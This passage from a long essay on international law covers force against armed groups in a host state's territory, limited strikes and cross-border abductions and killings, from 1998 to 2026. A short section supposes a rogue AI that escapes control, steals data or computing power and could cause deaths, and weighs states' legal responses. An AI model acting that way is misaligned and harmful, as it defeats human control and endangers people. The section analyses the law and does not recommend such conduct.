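Britain shows why the counts differ. Its prime minister used the phrase twice in public in 2015, but it appears in none of Britain's three letters to the Security Council about strikes in Iraq and Syria. Germany is on the longer list, but it relied on the narrower argument that Syria had lost effective control of the territory Islamic State held. Brunnée and Toope also give weight to a 2016 statement by the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 states, that Article 51 "is restrictive and should not be re-written or re-interpreted".

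These counts are about ten years old, and governments have continued to disagree. At a meeting of Security Council members and other states in 2021, Mexico rejected the doctrine, while India argued that it makes no difference whether the attacker is a state.

Gill and Tibori-Szabó have a good reply to the critics. They argue that the right to use force comes from the armed attack and the lack of any alternative, and that the host's failure is only evidence of that lack. If so, the doctrine applies the old necessity rule and does not need the support that a new rule would. The reply works only if an armed group can commit an armed attack without a state behind it, but Brunnée and Toope themselves find that governments have accepted this much more widely since 2001. The remaining dispute is about when the victim state may enter the host's territory.

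The doctrine is also vague. No treaty defines "unwilling" or "unable", and the victim state decides for itself whether the host is either. The Bethlehem Principles, rules proposed by a former British government legal adviser, would require a "strong, reasonable, and objective basis" for some of these judgements. Critics can use that standard to challenge a decision, but nobody has to approve it before the state uses force.

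### Tsagourias's account

Tsagourias, a professor at the University of Sheffield, tries to justify force against armed groups without relying on the host state's unwillingness or inability to act. He argues that an armed attack is a matter of fact, whoever commits it, and that the victim may defend itself against the attacker. Lawyers usually treat self-defence as an exception to the ban on force, and some infer that it must apply only between states, as the ban does. Tsagourias instead treats it as an independent right that is older than the UN Charter. The drafting history gives his argument some support, because an earlier version of Article 51 referred to an attack "by any State" and the drafters removed those words without recording why.

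He still has to explain why the victim may enter the host's territory, and he relies on Article 21 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. Article 21 excuses breaches of other obligations in the course of lawful self-defence, and in his view it covers the incidental violation of the host's sovereignty.

This is the weakest part of his argument. Article 21 appears to concern the attacker and the defender, and the Commission left open how far it affects third states such as the host. Bombing a building in another country also looks like both a trespass and a use of force against that country. Many lawyers regard the ban on force as a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that nothing can excuse breaking it.

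Tsagourias replies that Article 21 is a general rule and that only the ban on aggression clearly has peremptory status. He adds that host governments usually complain about violations of their sovereignty, not about an illegal use of force. But a government that complains about its sovereignty has not conceded that the bombing was something other than force. His article also sets aside necessity and proportionality, though a host that was already dealing with the group would have to rely on them for protection.

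### Afghanistan in 2001

The Security Council adopted resolution 1368 the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and resolution 1373 later that month. Both passed unanimously and recognised the right of self-defence, but neither authorised a war. NATO and the Organization of American States also treated the attacks as grounds for collective defence. Most governments supported or at least accepted the American-led invasion of Afghanistan.

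The wide acceptance of the war in Afghanistan is hard to reconcile with the test in *Nicaragua*. Under that test, the Taliban's support for al-Qaeda would not alone have made the attacks an armed attack by Afghanistan, and neither the United States nor the Council claimed that the Taliban controlled al-Qaeda. Supporters of the restrictive view can point out that the American and British letters to the Council stressed the Taliban's support and did not use the words "unwilling or unable". Some scholars attribute the acceptance of the war to passing sympathy, but the Council has reaffirmed both resolutions many times since.

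The United States had a strong case on necessity, because the Taliban had refused demands from both the Security Council and Washington to hand over bin Laden. Proportionality was harder to establish. The unwilling or unable doctrine would have covered strikes on al-Qaeda. Gill and Tibori-Szabó add that a host may not resist lawful defensive force, which could justify fighting Taliban troops who did so. Neither argument clearly extends to overthrowing the government. To justify that, the United States needed to show that the Taliban were involved enough in the attacks to share responsibility for them, or that al-Qaeda would remain a threat for as long as the Taliban ruled.

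### Doha in 2025

On 9 September 2025 Israel bombed a compound in Doha, Qatar, used by senior Hamas officials. The officials were taking part in ceasefire talks that Qatar was mediating with the United States and Egypt. The UN secretary-general and the leaders of Germany and Britain said that Israel had violated Qatar's sovereignty. The Security Council condemned the attack in a press statement that the United States supported.

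In *Striking Hamas in Qatar*, an analysis in the online law journal Just Security, a lawyer who had defended the doctrine for more than two decades thought Israel's strike was unlawful. He accepted that Hamas's armed attack on Israel was continuing, that the officials were probably legitimate targets and that the force was proportionate. But he was not convinced that Qatar was unwilling to act against them. Qatar could easily have expelled the men, and Israel had asked it to in the past, but there was no public sign of a recent demand.

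Israel was also negotiating with these men through Qatar. Qatari officials had briefed the Israelis on the talks early that day, and Hamas was due to reply within 12 hours. Israel could have ended the talks, demanded that Qatar arrest or expel the Hamas officials, and waited for an answer. A state can skip the warning if a leak would ruin the operation, but these men were not in hiding.

Dadkhah Aseman and Bagherzadeh, in *The Unwilling or Unable Doctrine and the Doha Strike*, worry that other mediators will be less willing to host one side's negotiators if doing so counts as harbouring them. Mediation can't protect people indefinitely if they are directing attacks from the host's territory, but it is a good reason to insist on a clear demand before using force.

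The strike failed the doctrine's own test, so the hostile reaction does not show that governments reject the doctrine. The reaction does suggest that a state using force needs a record of a recent, specific demand and the host state's answer. The United States had that record in 2001, although its demands were badly drafted.

### Force against a rogue AI

Nobody has settled how these rules apply to a rogue AI. Terranova's article deals with armed groups that use AI weapons, not with rogue AI.

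**Can a cyberattack by an AI be an armed attack?** In principle, a cyberattack can qualify if its effects are serious enough, such as killing people or causing major physical damage. But few if any known cyberattacks had reached even the lower threshold for a use of force, according to a 2019 article that Terranova cites. Stealing data or computing power would almost certainly fall short, while shutting down a power grid in winter and causing deaths could qualify. A victim of many smaller attacks might try to count them together as one armed attack, and would then have to argue that thousands of copies of a model are one attacker.

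On the restrictive view, even a lethal attack would not be enough unless it was attributable to a state. Tsagourias's account fits an AI better, because it depends on what happened and not on who did it. But he wrote about states and human groups, and intent could still be a problem. In a 2003 case about American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, the Court considered whether Iran had meant to hit particular ships. It is unclear how the Court would treat a model that crashed a hospital network while looking for more processors.

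Under the unwilling or unable doctrine, a host state's inability to stop a non-state actor can be enough to justify force without the host's consent. Terranova wants to drop "unable" from the doctrine. She argues that poor countries are the least able to counter AI weapons and would therefore lose the most protection from foreign force. Austria's 2024 paper on cyber law, as Tsagourias describes it, makes the host's inability part of the definition of an armed attack by a non-state actor, but does not say whether the victim may then strike the attacker or the host.

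A host state should seldom count as unable to stop an AI in a known data centre, since most governments can cut off the electricity. A host that lacks the expertise can accept foreign engineers, and if it refuses both to act and to accept help, it is unwilling. The victim state also has to show that force would help. If copies of the AI are running in five other countries, bombing one data centre may not stop the attack, which makes it harder to justify the bombing as necessary.

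The best legal ground depends on what the AI is doing and how the host has responded:

| Situation | Best ground | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is killing people and the host refuses to shut it down | Self-defence | The restrictive view, unless the attack is attributable to a state |
| The AI is stealing data and the host knowingly lets it run | Countermeasures | They cannot include force |
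| Grave harm is imminent and the host has tried to stop the AI but failed | The host's consent or, failing that, the plea of necessity | It may not excuse force |
| The AI has escaped, but no attack is imminent | Security Council authorisation | A veto |

Countermeasures are a better option than force when the host state knows about the AI and does nothing, because they respond to the host's own breach and do not require an armed attack. The injured state must first call on the host to comply, keep its response proportionate and stop once the host complies. It could, for instance, suspend a trade or aviation agreement. It might also disable the servers remotely without physical damage, if that counts as non-forcible. However, a remote shutdown may be hard to justify as a countermeasure, because countermeasures are meant to make the host do its duty, and a shutdown performs that duty in the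 host's place.

A state cannot take countermeasures against a host that has made every reasonable effort to stop attacks from its territory, but it may be able to plead necessity, which does not require the host to have done anything wrong. This plea is separate from the necessity test in self-defence. Under the International Law Commission's articles, it can excuse an otherwise unlawful act if that act is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger and does not seriously damage an essential interest of the host. The state that acts may still have to pay compensation. The plea could cover a remote shutdown of infected servers in the host state, but probably not one that also cut off the host's hospitals.

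The plea of necessity is much less certain to excuse a missile strike, because it cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm. *The Unable or Unwilling Doctrine* (Blum and Goldberg, 2022) would go further, arguing that necessity is the real basis for entering a host's territory to use force against an armed group. If the host was unable to act, the victim state would have to pay for any damage except harm to legitimate targets. The idea comes from private law, where a person who damages someone else's property to escape a danger may have to pay for it. Compensation would also give a weak host a reason to consent.

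A state cannot use the plea if it contributed to the danger. If the AI escaped from a company in the state that wants to act, the host could argue that that state failed to regulate its own developers and should not be able to rely on the resulting emergency.

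## Using limited strikes: 1998 and the strikes of 2025 and 2026

A government that decides to use force often considers a limited strike before a raid or an invasion, because missiles and aircraft put few of its own people at risk. It can use the strike to try to kill the sheltered actor, destroy the actor's facilities, or frighten the host into dealing with the actor.

To kill a leader, the attacker has to know where he will be when the missile arrives and take him by surprise. Even then the strike can miss, as Israel's did when it targeted senior Hamas officials in Doha. Destroying a facility is easier, but a training camp is cheap to rebuild. To frighten the host into complying, the attacker needs a clear demand, a believable threat of more strikes and an assurance that the strikes will stop if the host complies. Only this last aim is coercion, while the other two are brute force. The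 aims also conflict, since an attacker that wants to surprise a leader cannot first give his host a deadline.

### The missiles of 20 August 1998

Al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania on 7 August 1998. The next day the CIA's director told President Clinton's advisers that he expected terrorist leaders, including bin Laden, to gather at a camp near Khost in eastern Afghanistan. The date of that meeting helps to explain why the United States waited 13 days to attack. Clinton said when he announced the attack that intelligence had pointed to a "gathering of key terrorist leaders" at the site that day, the Associated Press reported.

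American ships fired 75 to 100 Tomahawk cruise missiles at the camps and at the al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum, Sudan, according to Flight International. The missiles bound for Khost had to cross Pakistan, which had tested nuclear weapons that May and might have mistaken them for an Indian attack. According to cables published by the National Security Archive (2005), General Joseph Ralston, the second most senior American officer, was in Islamabad that evening to explain the missiles if Pakistan's air defences detected them. The air defences did not detect them, and Pakistani officials were furious afterwards.

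The missiles hit the camps but killed no al-Qaeda leader. A CIA review concluded that they had probably missed bin Laden by a few hours. According to an American cable of 9 September, in a National Security Archive collection (2008), they reportedly killed about 20 Pakistanis and 15 Arabs. In Khartoum, the missiles wrecked the plant. Sudanese sources first reported up to 300 people missing, but the death toll usually given is one, a watchman.

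### The evidence against al-Shifa

Samuel Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, defended the choice of target that October in an article that The Washington Times (2005) later excerpted. He wrote that bin Laden wanted to kill Americans on a large scale and had been seeking chemical weapons, so leaving the plant alone would have been "the height of irresponsibility". The evidence linking the plant to chemical weapons was a soil sample in which a laboratory had found EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. The CIA concluded that only VX production could explain so much EMPTA in the sample, and ruled out an accident, according to The New York Review of Books. American officials also linked the plant to bin Laden because they believed that he had invested in Sudan's military industries, and that these had a stake in the plant.

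Critics attacked every part of this case. There was only one soil sample, which a CIA agent had taken outside the plant. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) reports that the agent apparently collected it two months before the attack, that the laboratory analysed it a month later, and that officials released little else. A weapons expert told CBS News that "soil samples don't lie", but even an accurate sample shows only that a chemical was in the ground, not who put it there or what went on inside the building.

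The ruins held thousands of medicine bottles and pill packets, which prove that the plant made medicines but don't rule out that it also made something else. Kroll Associates, a private investigation firm, found no sign of secret activity and no unusual security, according to the left-wing news site WSWS (1999). Kroll was working for the plant's owner, Saleh Idris, so it was not a neutral source. But the US government would not let independent analysts check its evidence.

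The ownership claim was even weaker. Idris had bought the plant only months earlier, and American officials seem to have learned this after they destroyed it. They froze about $24 million of his money, then released it in 1999 when he sued. Jamal al-Fadl, a former al-Qaeda member, later testified that chemical weapons work took place at a compound in Hilat Koko, a few miles away. The United States may therefore have hit the wrong site in the right city, though that would not explain the EMPTA at al-Shifa.

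Clinton's advisers stood by the decision, but the 9/11 Commission knew of no independent evidence to support the CIA's assessment. The suspicion was reasonable, but the evidence was too weak to justify destroying a medicine factory that journalists could walk through the next day. Sudan had also expelled bin Laden two years earlier, as the United States wanted. Washington had other complaints about Sudan, but a government deciding in 1998 whether to expel him could see that doing so had not protected Sudan from an American strike.

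### Mullah Omar after the strikes

On 21 August Omar declared that the Taliban would never hand over bin Laden and would protect him "with our blood at all costs". The next day he telephoned the State Department, the only time he is known to have spoken directly to an American official. He suggested that Clinton resign, predicted that the strikes would unite Muslims behind bin Laden and cause more attacks, and asked for proof of bin Laden's guilt. The official who took the call thought he was "in no way threatening". According to CBS News, Omar also said privately that he was open to negotiating over bin Laden's presence. Washington sent a summary of its evidence on 23 August. The Taliban called it "too general", and two of their clerics ruled that Muslims had a duty to protect bin Laden.

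Saudi Arabia had seemed the best hope of persuading Omar. Its intelligence chief, Prince Turki al-Faisal, visited him in June 1998 and believed Omar had promised to expel bin Laden. When Turki returned in September, Omar refused and questioned the legitimacy of the Saudi government for allowing American troops in the kingdom. Saudi Arabia recalled its envoy from Kabul and expelled Taliban diplomats.

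The missiles struck after the promise and before the refusal, and this timing is the best evidence that they did harm, though it is not conclusive. Turki may have heard a firmer promise in June than Omar meant to give. The Taliban may also have felt less need for Saudi money after capturing the northern city of Mazar-e-Sharif that August.

American diplomats also thought Omar was drawing closer to bin Laden's ideas, though they never met him and were guessing at his state of mind. In October they reported that the two men often ate together, and feared that the Taliban might adopt bin Laden's cause. A cable of 31 December 1998, published by the National Security Archive, noted that Omar had twice criticised, "perhaps under the influence of bin Ladin", the American presence in the Gulf, a subject that seldom concerned Afghans.

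Yet the strikes did frighten some of the Taliban. Hamid Karzai, then a minor politician, told the Americans that several Taliban officials were very unhappy with Omar for bringing the United States against Afghanistan. In November Omar's aide Wakil Ahmed said that the Taliban would have hit Washington if they could, but that they wanted no more strikes. In October the State Department had already called the strikes "a wasting asset" and wanted to increase the pressure before the fear faded.

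The Clinton administration never fired a second salvo at bin Laden after the missile strikes of August 1998. On 20 December 1998 the CIA heard that he would spend the night at a house in Kandahar. General Anthony Zinni predicted that a strike would cause well over 200 casualties and damage a nearby mosque, while an intelligence officer on the Joint Staff estimated about half as many casualties. Clinton's advisers doubted the source and decided against a strike. Later intelligence suggested that bin Laden had left before the missiles would have landed.

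By then bin Laden was harder to find, because after August he changed his sleeping place often and added bodyguards. The Washington Times (2004) reported that the Commission's staff called the lack of "actionable intelligence" the "paramount limitation" on every proposal to use force. A 1999 study at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, warned that the August strikes might have shown bin Laden that the United States could achieve little from a distance and would not risk its own troops. The study also found benefits, in particular that the strikes drew attention to the Taliban's tie to bin Laden, which made it harder for the Taliban to win diplomatic recognition.

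### India's strikes on Pakistan, May 2025

Early on 7 May 2025, 15 days after the Pahalgam shootings, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. They included the headquarters of Jaish-e-Mohammed in Bahawalpur and of Lashkar-e-Taiba in Muridke, both in Punjab and well outside the disputed territory. India called the attack "focused, measured and non-escalatory" and said it had avoided military targets.

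India said it had killed more than 100 militants, while Pakistan said India had hit mosques and homes and killed 31 civilians. Masood Azhar announced that ten members of his family and four associates had died in Bahawalpur. If so, India had hit a place that Jaish-e-Mohammed used, but had also killed children.

India's limited strikes escalated into four days of drone, missile and artillery exchanges with Pakistan. Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft on the first night, though the two sides dispute how many. India struck Pakistani air bases on 10 May, and a ceasefire began that evening. Pakistan reported losing about 40 civilians and more than ten members of its armed forces, and India reported about 20 civilian deaths.

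The groups lost buildings and people but not their founders. Indian officials later said that both were moving camps towards the Afghan border, further from India. That would make the camps harder to hit but would not shut them down.

Pakistan's army became more popular, and the government promoted its chief, Asim Munir, to field marshal. Uniformed officers attended a funeral in Muridke. India said the man leading the prayers was a Lashkar-e-Taiba figure on an American sanctions list, while Pakistan described him as an ordinary preacher. Pakistan did not follow with trials like those it held while on the FATF grey list, and in 2026 India was still complaining that the groups operated openly.

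India had also hoped to deter future attacks, and its officials said they would treat another one as an act of war. In November 2025 a car exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi and killed more than a dozen people. Indian investigators linked the suspects to Jaish-e-Mohammed, but India did not strike Pakistan in response. It may have lacked proof that anyone in Pakistan ordered the attack, or it may have been deterred by its losses in the May fighting.

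### Pakistan's campaign against the Afghan Taliban

Pakistan soon made the same accusation against Afghanistan. It wants the Afghan Taliban to dismantle the bases of the Pakistani Taliban, or TTP. According to EUAA's *Clashes and airstrikes involving Pakistan*, fighting broke out in October 2025, when Pakistan bombed Kabul and the border town of Spin Boldak, and a ceasefire paused it on 19 October.

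The fighting resumed in February 2026. Pakistan struck two Afghan border provinces on 21 February after suicide bombings in Pakistan, and the Taliban attacked Pakistani military posts five days later. Pakistan then announced Operation Ghazab lil-Haq ("Righteous Fury") and declared "open war" (Becatoros, 2026, *UN says nearly 500 Afghan civilians have been killed in Pakistan-Afghanistan fighting*).

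The UN mission in Afghanistan, UNAMA, counts the civilian casualties. It requires at least three independent types of source for each incident.

| Period | Civilians killed in Afghanistan | Civilians injured |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 70 | 477 |
| January–March 2026 | 372 | 397 |
| April–June 2026 | 57 | 342 |

The figures do not cover Pakistan, where UNAMA has no mandate and the government has published no total for civilians killed in the cross-border fighting. By September the UN had reported more than 1,100 civilian deaths and injuries in Afghanistan in 2026 (Ahmed, 2026, *Pakistan urges Afghan Taliban to stop militants from carrying out cross-border attacks*).

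More than a third of those casualties came from one attack. On the evening of 16 March, Pakistani aircraft hit the Omid drug rehabilitation hospital in Kabul as patients were leaving prayers. UNAMA's *Cross-border civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (2026) confirms at least 269 deaths and 122 injuries, and warns that the real toll may be much higher. The Taliban say more than 411 people died. Pakistan denies hitting a hospital. It says it struck drone and ammunition stores, and cites secondary explosions in its video footage as proof.

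Pakistan may have hit an ammunition store somewhere in Kabul that night, but this would not explain the damage UNAMA's staff saw at the hospital, where they concluded three airstrikes had landed. Satellite images showed no weapons or ammunition at the hospital, according to *Switched Sides*, a student article in the Fordham International Law Journal. *Switched Sides* argues that the strike was unlawful whether or not Pakistan had a right of self-defence.

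The two sides paused for the Eid holiday and began talks in China on 1 April. Pakistan bombed three provinces on 28 June, the day after gunmen attacked a security post in Karachi. UNAMA's *Update on cross-border civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (2026) counted 28 civilians killed and 189 injured. Most of these casualties were in one village in Paktya province, where a second strike, about twenty minutes after the first, hit people digging survivors out of the rubble. Pakistan said it had destroyed three militant sanctuaries and killed 25 militants.

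After nearly three months of relative calm, Pakistan struck again on 21 September. It claimed to have killed 28 militants, while the UN confirmed three civilian deaths, according to Reuters' *Pakistan says it killed 28 militants* (2026). On 1 October, Pakistan claimed to have killed another 22, while the UN counted ten dead civilians, most of them children, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN says strikes kill 10 civilians in Afghanistan*.

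The TTP kept attacking. Pakistan's list of attacks for May and June 2026 includes the assault in Karachi and suicide bombings at a police station and a military post. Pakistan told the UN that militants had killed 1,200 people in the country in 2025. *Taliban's double game* (Tahir, 2026) cites a Pakistani tally of 1,327 deaths from Afghan-based terrorism by early October 2026. The two counts may not cover the same attacks, but they provide no evidence that the campaign reduced the violence.

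The Afghan Taliban publicly deny sheltering the TTP and accuse Pakistan of harbouring groups hostile to them. According to Pakistani accounts, they admit in private talks that the TTP is there, promise to act and then delay. One Pakistani analyst attributes this to fear, because the TTP has deep ties to the Taliban's middle-ranking commanders, who might revolt if their leaders moved against it. But a retired Pakistani general thinks a single decree from the Taliban's supreme leader would end the problem. If the analyst is right, the domestic cost of acting, K, is very high, and bombing raises it further, because a Taliban leader who then moves against the TTP appears to be obeying Pakistan.

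At the end of October, Pakistan was still accusing the Taliban of a "persistent refusal to address terrorism", according to PTI's *Terrorism is 'red-line'* (2026).

### Whether the hosts changed their conduct

| | United States, 1998 | India, May 2025 | Pakistan, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's account | It hit terrorist camps and a nerve gas plant | It hit militant headquarters and killed over 100 militants | It hit TTP camps and weapons stores |
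| Host's account | The Taliban said it killed innocent Afghans; Sudan said the plant made medicines | It hit mosques and homes | It hit homes and a hospital |
| Effect on the actor | Trainees died; bin Laden hid more carefully | Buildings destroyed; founders survived | Pakistan reports militants killed; TTP attacks continued |
| Effect on the host's conduct | The Taliban refused more firmly | No visible crackdown | No public change by October 2026; some reported detentions in November |

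None of the hosts did what the attacker wanted in the months after the first strikes. Nobody can know what they would have done without them, and the Taliban might have kept sheltering bin Laden anyway. The detentions of November 2026 came after more than a year of fighting, border closures and mediation by several governments, so even if they prove genuine, they cannot be attributed to the bombing alone.

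The three attackers had different problems. The United States frightened some Taliban officials but let the fear fade. Pakistan kept bombing, so the Taliban could hardly doubt its threats, but they had little reason to trust a promise to stop. In March Pakistan said it would resume the operation after "any terrorist incident", which meant the Taliban could be bombed again for attacks they might not be able to prevent. India stopped after four days, but its strikes had made concessions by Pakistan look like defeat.

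Turkey got Syria to expel the PKK's leader in 1998 by putting troops on the border and threatening war, without bombing Damascus. Expelling one man was much easier than what Pakistan asked of the Taliban. But Syria could also avoid all of the punishment by giving way, which a host that has already been bombed cannot do.

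## Seizing or killing the sheltered person without the host's consent

If a coercing state cannot change the host's mind, it can seize the sheltered person for trial or kill him where he lives. This is brute force, so the host's willingness and strength matter much less, but the state must do the work that the host's police would have done.

A state that tries to seize or kill a sheltered person without the host's consent needs to know exactly where the person will be, often to the hour. Its agents need a way to reach him and, if the state wants a prisoner, a way to bring him out. Its leaders must accept a breach with the host and have a plan in case the attempt fails. In September 1997, Israeli agents poisoned Khaled Mashal, a Hamas leader, in Jordan's capital. Jordan caught two of them, and to get them back Israel had to supply the antidote and free Hamas's founder from prison.

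| | Pressing the host | Quiet handover | Acting without the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds the person | Mainly the host's police | Usually both states | The coercing state |
| Warning he gets | Often months | Little, unless an official leaks | None, if the secret holds |
| Cost to the host's rulers | They give way in public | Low while it stays secret | Humiliation, but they have betrayed nobody |
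| If it fails | He stays, and talks can continue | He may flee | Captured agents, dead bystanders or a better-hidden target |

Pressing the host can spoil a later raid by warning the person, and a raid makes the host less likely to help next time.

### Three abductions

Israel took about three years to capture Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps. AFP's account, *The Mossad mission to capture architect of Holocaust*, begins with a 1957 tip from a German prosecutor that Eichmann was living in Argentina under a false name. Agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, confirmed his identity in March 1960. On 11 May they grabbed him as he got off his usual bus home, then hid him in a rented house. Nine days later they flew him out, drugged and dressed as airline crew, on the plane that had brought an Israeli delegation to Argentina's 150th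 anniversary celebrations.

Israel's prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, had accepted the diplomatic risk in advance, according to the Israel State Archives' *Behind the scenes at the Eichmann Trial*. Argentina recalled its ambassador and asked the UN Security Council to order Eichmann's return. *Security Council resolution 138 (1960)* passed by eight votes to none, with Poland and the Soviet Union abstaining and Argentina not voting. The Council warned that such acts could endanger peace if repeated and asked Israel for "appropriate reparation", but did not order Eichmann's return. On 3 August, six weeks after the vote, the two governments ended the dispute with a joint statement that included an Israeli apology. Israel hanged Eichmann in 1962.

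In the second case, the host state was already investigating the man rather than protecting him. Abu Omar was an Egyptian imam with refugee status in Italy. CIA officers, helped by Italian military intelligence, took him off a Milan street in February 2003. The American team had spent weeks in Milan beforehand, and Italian police later reconstructed its movements from phone and hotel records. The CIA sent Abu Omar to Egypt, where he says interrogators tortured him.

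Italian courts convicted 26 Americans in their absence, but the justice ministry never pursued their extradition, according to the American Society of International Law. Portugal did detain one of the convicted officers, Sabrina De Sousa, at Lisbon airport in 2015 on an Italian warrant, VICE News reported. Italy's highest court quashed the convictions of five Italian agents on grounds of state secrecy. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that Italy had violated Abu Omar's rights, including the right not to be tortured (*The CIA's abduction and extrajudicial transfer to Egypt of the imam Abu Omar*, 2016).

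The United States waited longest to seize Abu Anas al-Libi, whom it had indicted in 2000 over the embassy bombings in East Africa. On 5 October 2013 American soldiers seized him in Tripoli as he returned from morning prayers, according to DW's *Libya questions 'kidnapping'* (2013). Libya's government called it a kidnapping and summoned the American ambassador. According to The Washington Times (2013), the Pentagon replied that it was holding him lawfully under the law of war.

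Libya's government was friendly to Washington but could not control the militias in its own capital, so it could hardly have arrested al-Libi itself. Even being suspected of helping the Americans was dangerous for the government, which denied claims that it had known about the raid, according to GBH's *U.S. Captures Al-Qaida Leader After Raids in Libya and Somalia* (2013). Five days after the raid, gunmen took the prime minister, Ali Zeidan, from a hotel and held him for several hours. Early reports linked this to anger over the raid, while Zeidan blamed Islamist politicians, according to CounterVortex's *Qaeda commander claimed captured in Libya*. Al-Libi died in an American hospital in January 2015, before his trial.

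### Two killings

The CIA spent years looking for bin Laden's courier and traced him to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, in August 2010. Nobody had a clear picture of bin Laden there, and President Obama later described the odds as "a 55/45 situation". American officials did not tell Pakistan because they feared someone would warn bin Laden.

On the night of 1–2 May 2011, US Navy SEALs flew in by helicopter from Afghanistan and killed bin Laden, three other men and a woman. One helicopter crashed in the compound. Obama had insisted on a reserve force and spare aircraft, and the team left on one of the spare aircraft after about 40 minutes.

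Pakistan's parliament condemned the raid that killed Osama bin Laden as a violation of sovereignty. The Security Council welcomed the news of his death, a much warmer response than Israel had received in 1960 for abducting Adolf Eichmann. No court ruled on the raid. Terranova notes that the State Department's legal adviser defended it partly on the basis of the unwilling or unable doctrine. The worst harm came later and fell on Pakistanis. The CIA had used a doctor's vaccination drive as cover for trying to collect DNA from the compound. Pakistan imprisoned the doctor, and many parents became suspicious of vaccinators.

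The United States killed Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's successor, about four months after senior officials were first briefed. The White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on a U.S. Counterterrorism Operation* (2022) gives the American account. Officials had known for several years of a network that supported him. In 2022 they found his family in a house in Kabul, and later identified him there. He never seemed to leave, but he often stood on the balcony. Analysts studied the building's construction so that a strike would not bring it down on his relatives, and President Biden examined a model of it.

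On 31 July 2022 a drone fired two missiles at the balcony of Ayman al-Zawahiri's house in Kabul, killing him. No Americans were on the ground, and the White House said that nobody else died. A small group of US government lawyers had approved him as a target because he was still leading al-Qaeda. The United States had not warned the Taliban, who condemned the strike. Members of the Haqqani network moved al-Zawahiri's family and sealed off the house. The two sides still had some dealings after the strike. Biden had worried about Mark Frerichs, an American hostage in Afghanistan, but the Taliban freed him in a prisoner exchange seven weeks later.

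### A quiet handover

Sometimes the host lets foreign agents in and says little about it. On 25 January 1993 Mir Aimal Kasi, also known as Kansi, shot dead two CIA employees outside the agency's headquarters in Virginia. He returned to Pakistan the next day, and in April the United States reportedly requested his extradition, according to Amnesty International. He spent most of the next four and a half years in Afghanistan, according to LexPlug's *Kasi v. Commonwealth*. On 15 June 1997 FBI agents seized him in a hotel in Dera Ghazi Khan, Pakistan.

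Pakistan's government reportedly agreed to the operation and helped carry it out, but it bypassed its own extradition courts. Amnesty International's *Imminent execution of Mir Aimal Kasi raises fears for others* (2002) calls the seizure an abduction and mentions similar transfers under three Pakistani leaders. The arrangement suited both governments. Pakistan had no use for Kasi, so B was low, and avoiding a public hearing kept K low. The risk of revenge remained, and two days after an American jury convicted Kasi, gunmen in Karachi killed four American oil company employees and their driver. Kasi also lost the chance to contest his transfer, which is the main objection to such deals.

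### Why many courts try people who were abducted

Kasi argued that Virginia could not try him because the FBI had abducted him. The state's courts rejected this argument, and his federal appeal failed in 2002, according to Casemine's *Clarifying Jurisdictional Limits in Forcible Abduction Cases*. American courts apply the *Ker–Frisbie* doctrine, named after Supreme Court cases of 1886 and 1952, under which abducting a person does not take away a court's power to try them.

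The reasoning is that a cross-border abduction wrongs the state where the person was seized. That state can protest, seek reparation or drop the matter, but the accused cannot complain on its behalf. In Jerusalem, Eichmann's prosecutor cited American precedents and presented Israel's agreement with Argentina, according to JTA's *U.S. Court Judgments Cited by Prosecution to Justify Eichmann Trial*.

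American drug agents paid Mexicans to seize a doctor, Humberto Álvarez-Machain. The agents suspected him of keeping one of their colleagues alive so that others could go on torturing him. In *Alvarez-Machain* (1992), the US Supreme Court ruled six to three that Álvarez-Machain's trial could proceed because the extradition treaty with Mexico did not mention forcible abductions, as SCOTUSblog explains.

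That reading is strained, because the treaty's purpose is to let states obtain suspects lawfully. Carlos Moreno argues in *America's Right to Kidnap* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the ruling gives governments an incentive to abduct suspects, because they face no penalty in court for doing so. The doctor's case supports this criticism, since he was acquitted for lack of evidence but the Supreme Court rejected his claims for compensation in 2004.

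Courts in three other common-law countries have refused to try such defendants:

- **South Africa.** In *Ebrahim* (1991), the highest appeal court held that South African courts could not try a man whom the state had abducted from a neighbouring country.
- **Britain.** In *Bennett* (1994), the House of Lords stopped a prosecution because the British authorities had helped to get round extradition procedures.
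- **Australia.** In *Moti*, the High Court held that the goal of prosecution does not justify "any and every means" of bringing in the accused, as the Lowy Institute reports.

These courts were protecting the integrity of their own proceedings and did not want to help their government benefit from breaking the law, however strong the evidence was. Amnesty International's *Eichmann Supreme Court Judgment* (2012) lists the Israeli court's treatment of abduction among the parts of the judgment that have "not stood the test of time". A government that wants a trial therefore has to check how its own courts would respond before it sends anyone to seize the suspect.

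Even in the United States, the federal appeals court that covers New York has held that a defendant may avoid trial if his captors treated him with extreme cruelty, but Moreno notes that nobody has since used this exception successfully.

The same appeals court would hear any appeal by Nicolás Maduro, whom American forces seized in Caracas on 3 January 2026. Maduro ruled Venezuela, so he was not a sheltered actor, but his case tests the same doctrine. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Is Nicolás Maduro Immune from Prosecution in U.S. Courts?* says there is "no doubt" that the seizure broke international law. The Congressional Research Service's *The United States' Prosecution of Nicolás Maduro Moros* (2026) reports that a US Justice Department memorandum, written 11 days before the seizure, argued that as a matter of domestic law, international law does not restrict the president.

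Maduro's lawyers also claim that he is immune as a head of state, a defence that Eichmann and Kasi did not have. Manuel Noriega, the Panamanian ruler whom American forces captured after invading in 1989, lost the same claim because the United States had never recognised him as head of state. *Fiscalía de NY usa silencio del "Rodrigato" para pedir que se rechace* (Prado, 2026) reports that prosecutors made a similar argument against Maduro on 30 November and added that Venezuela's present government has not claimed immunity for him. His trial is due to start on 14 June 2027, according to *Maduro Gets New Judge, Analisa Torres* (Lopez, 2026).

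### What removing one person achieves

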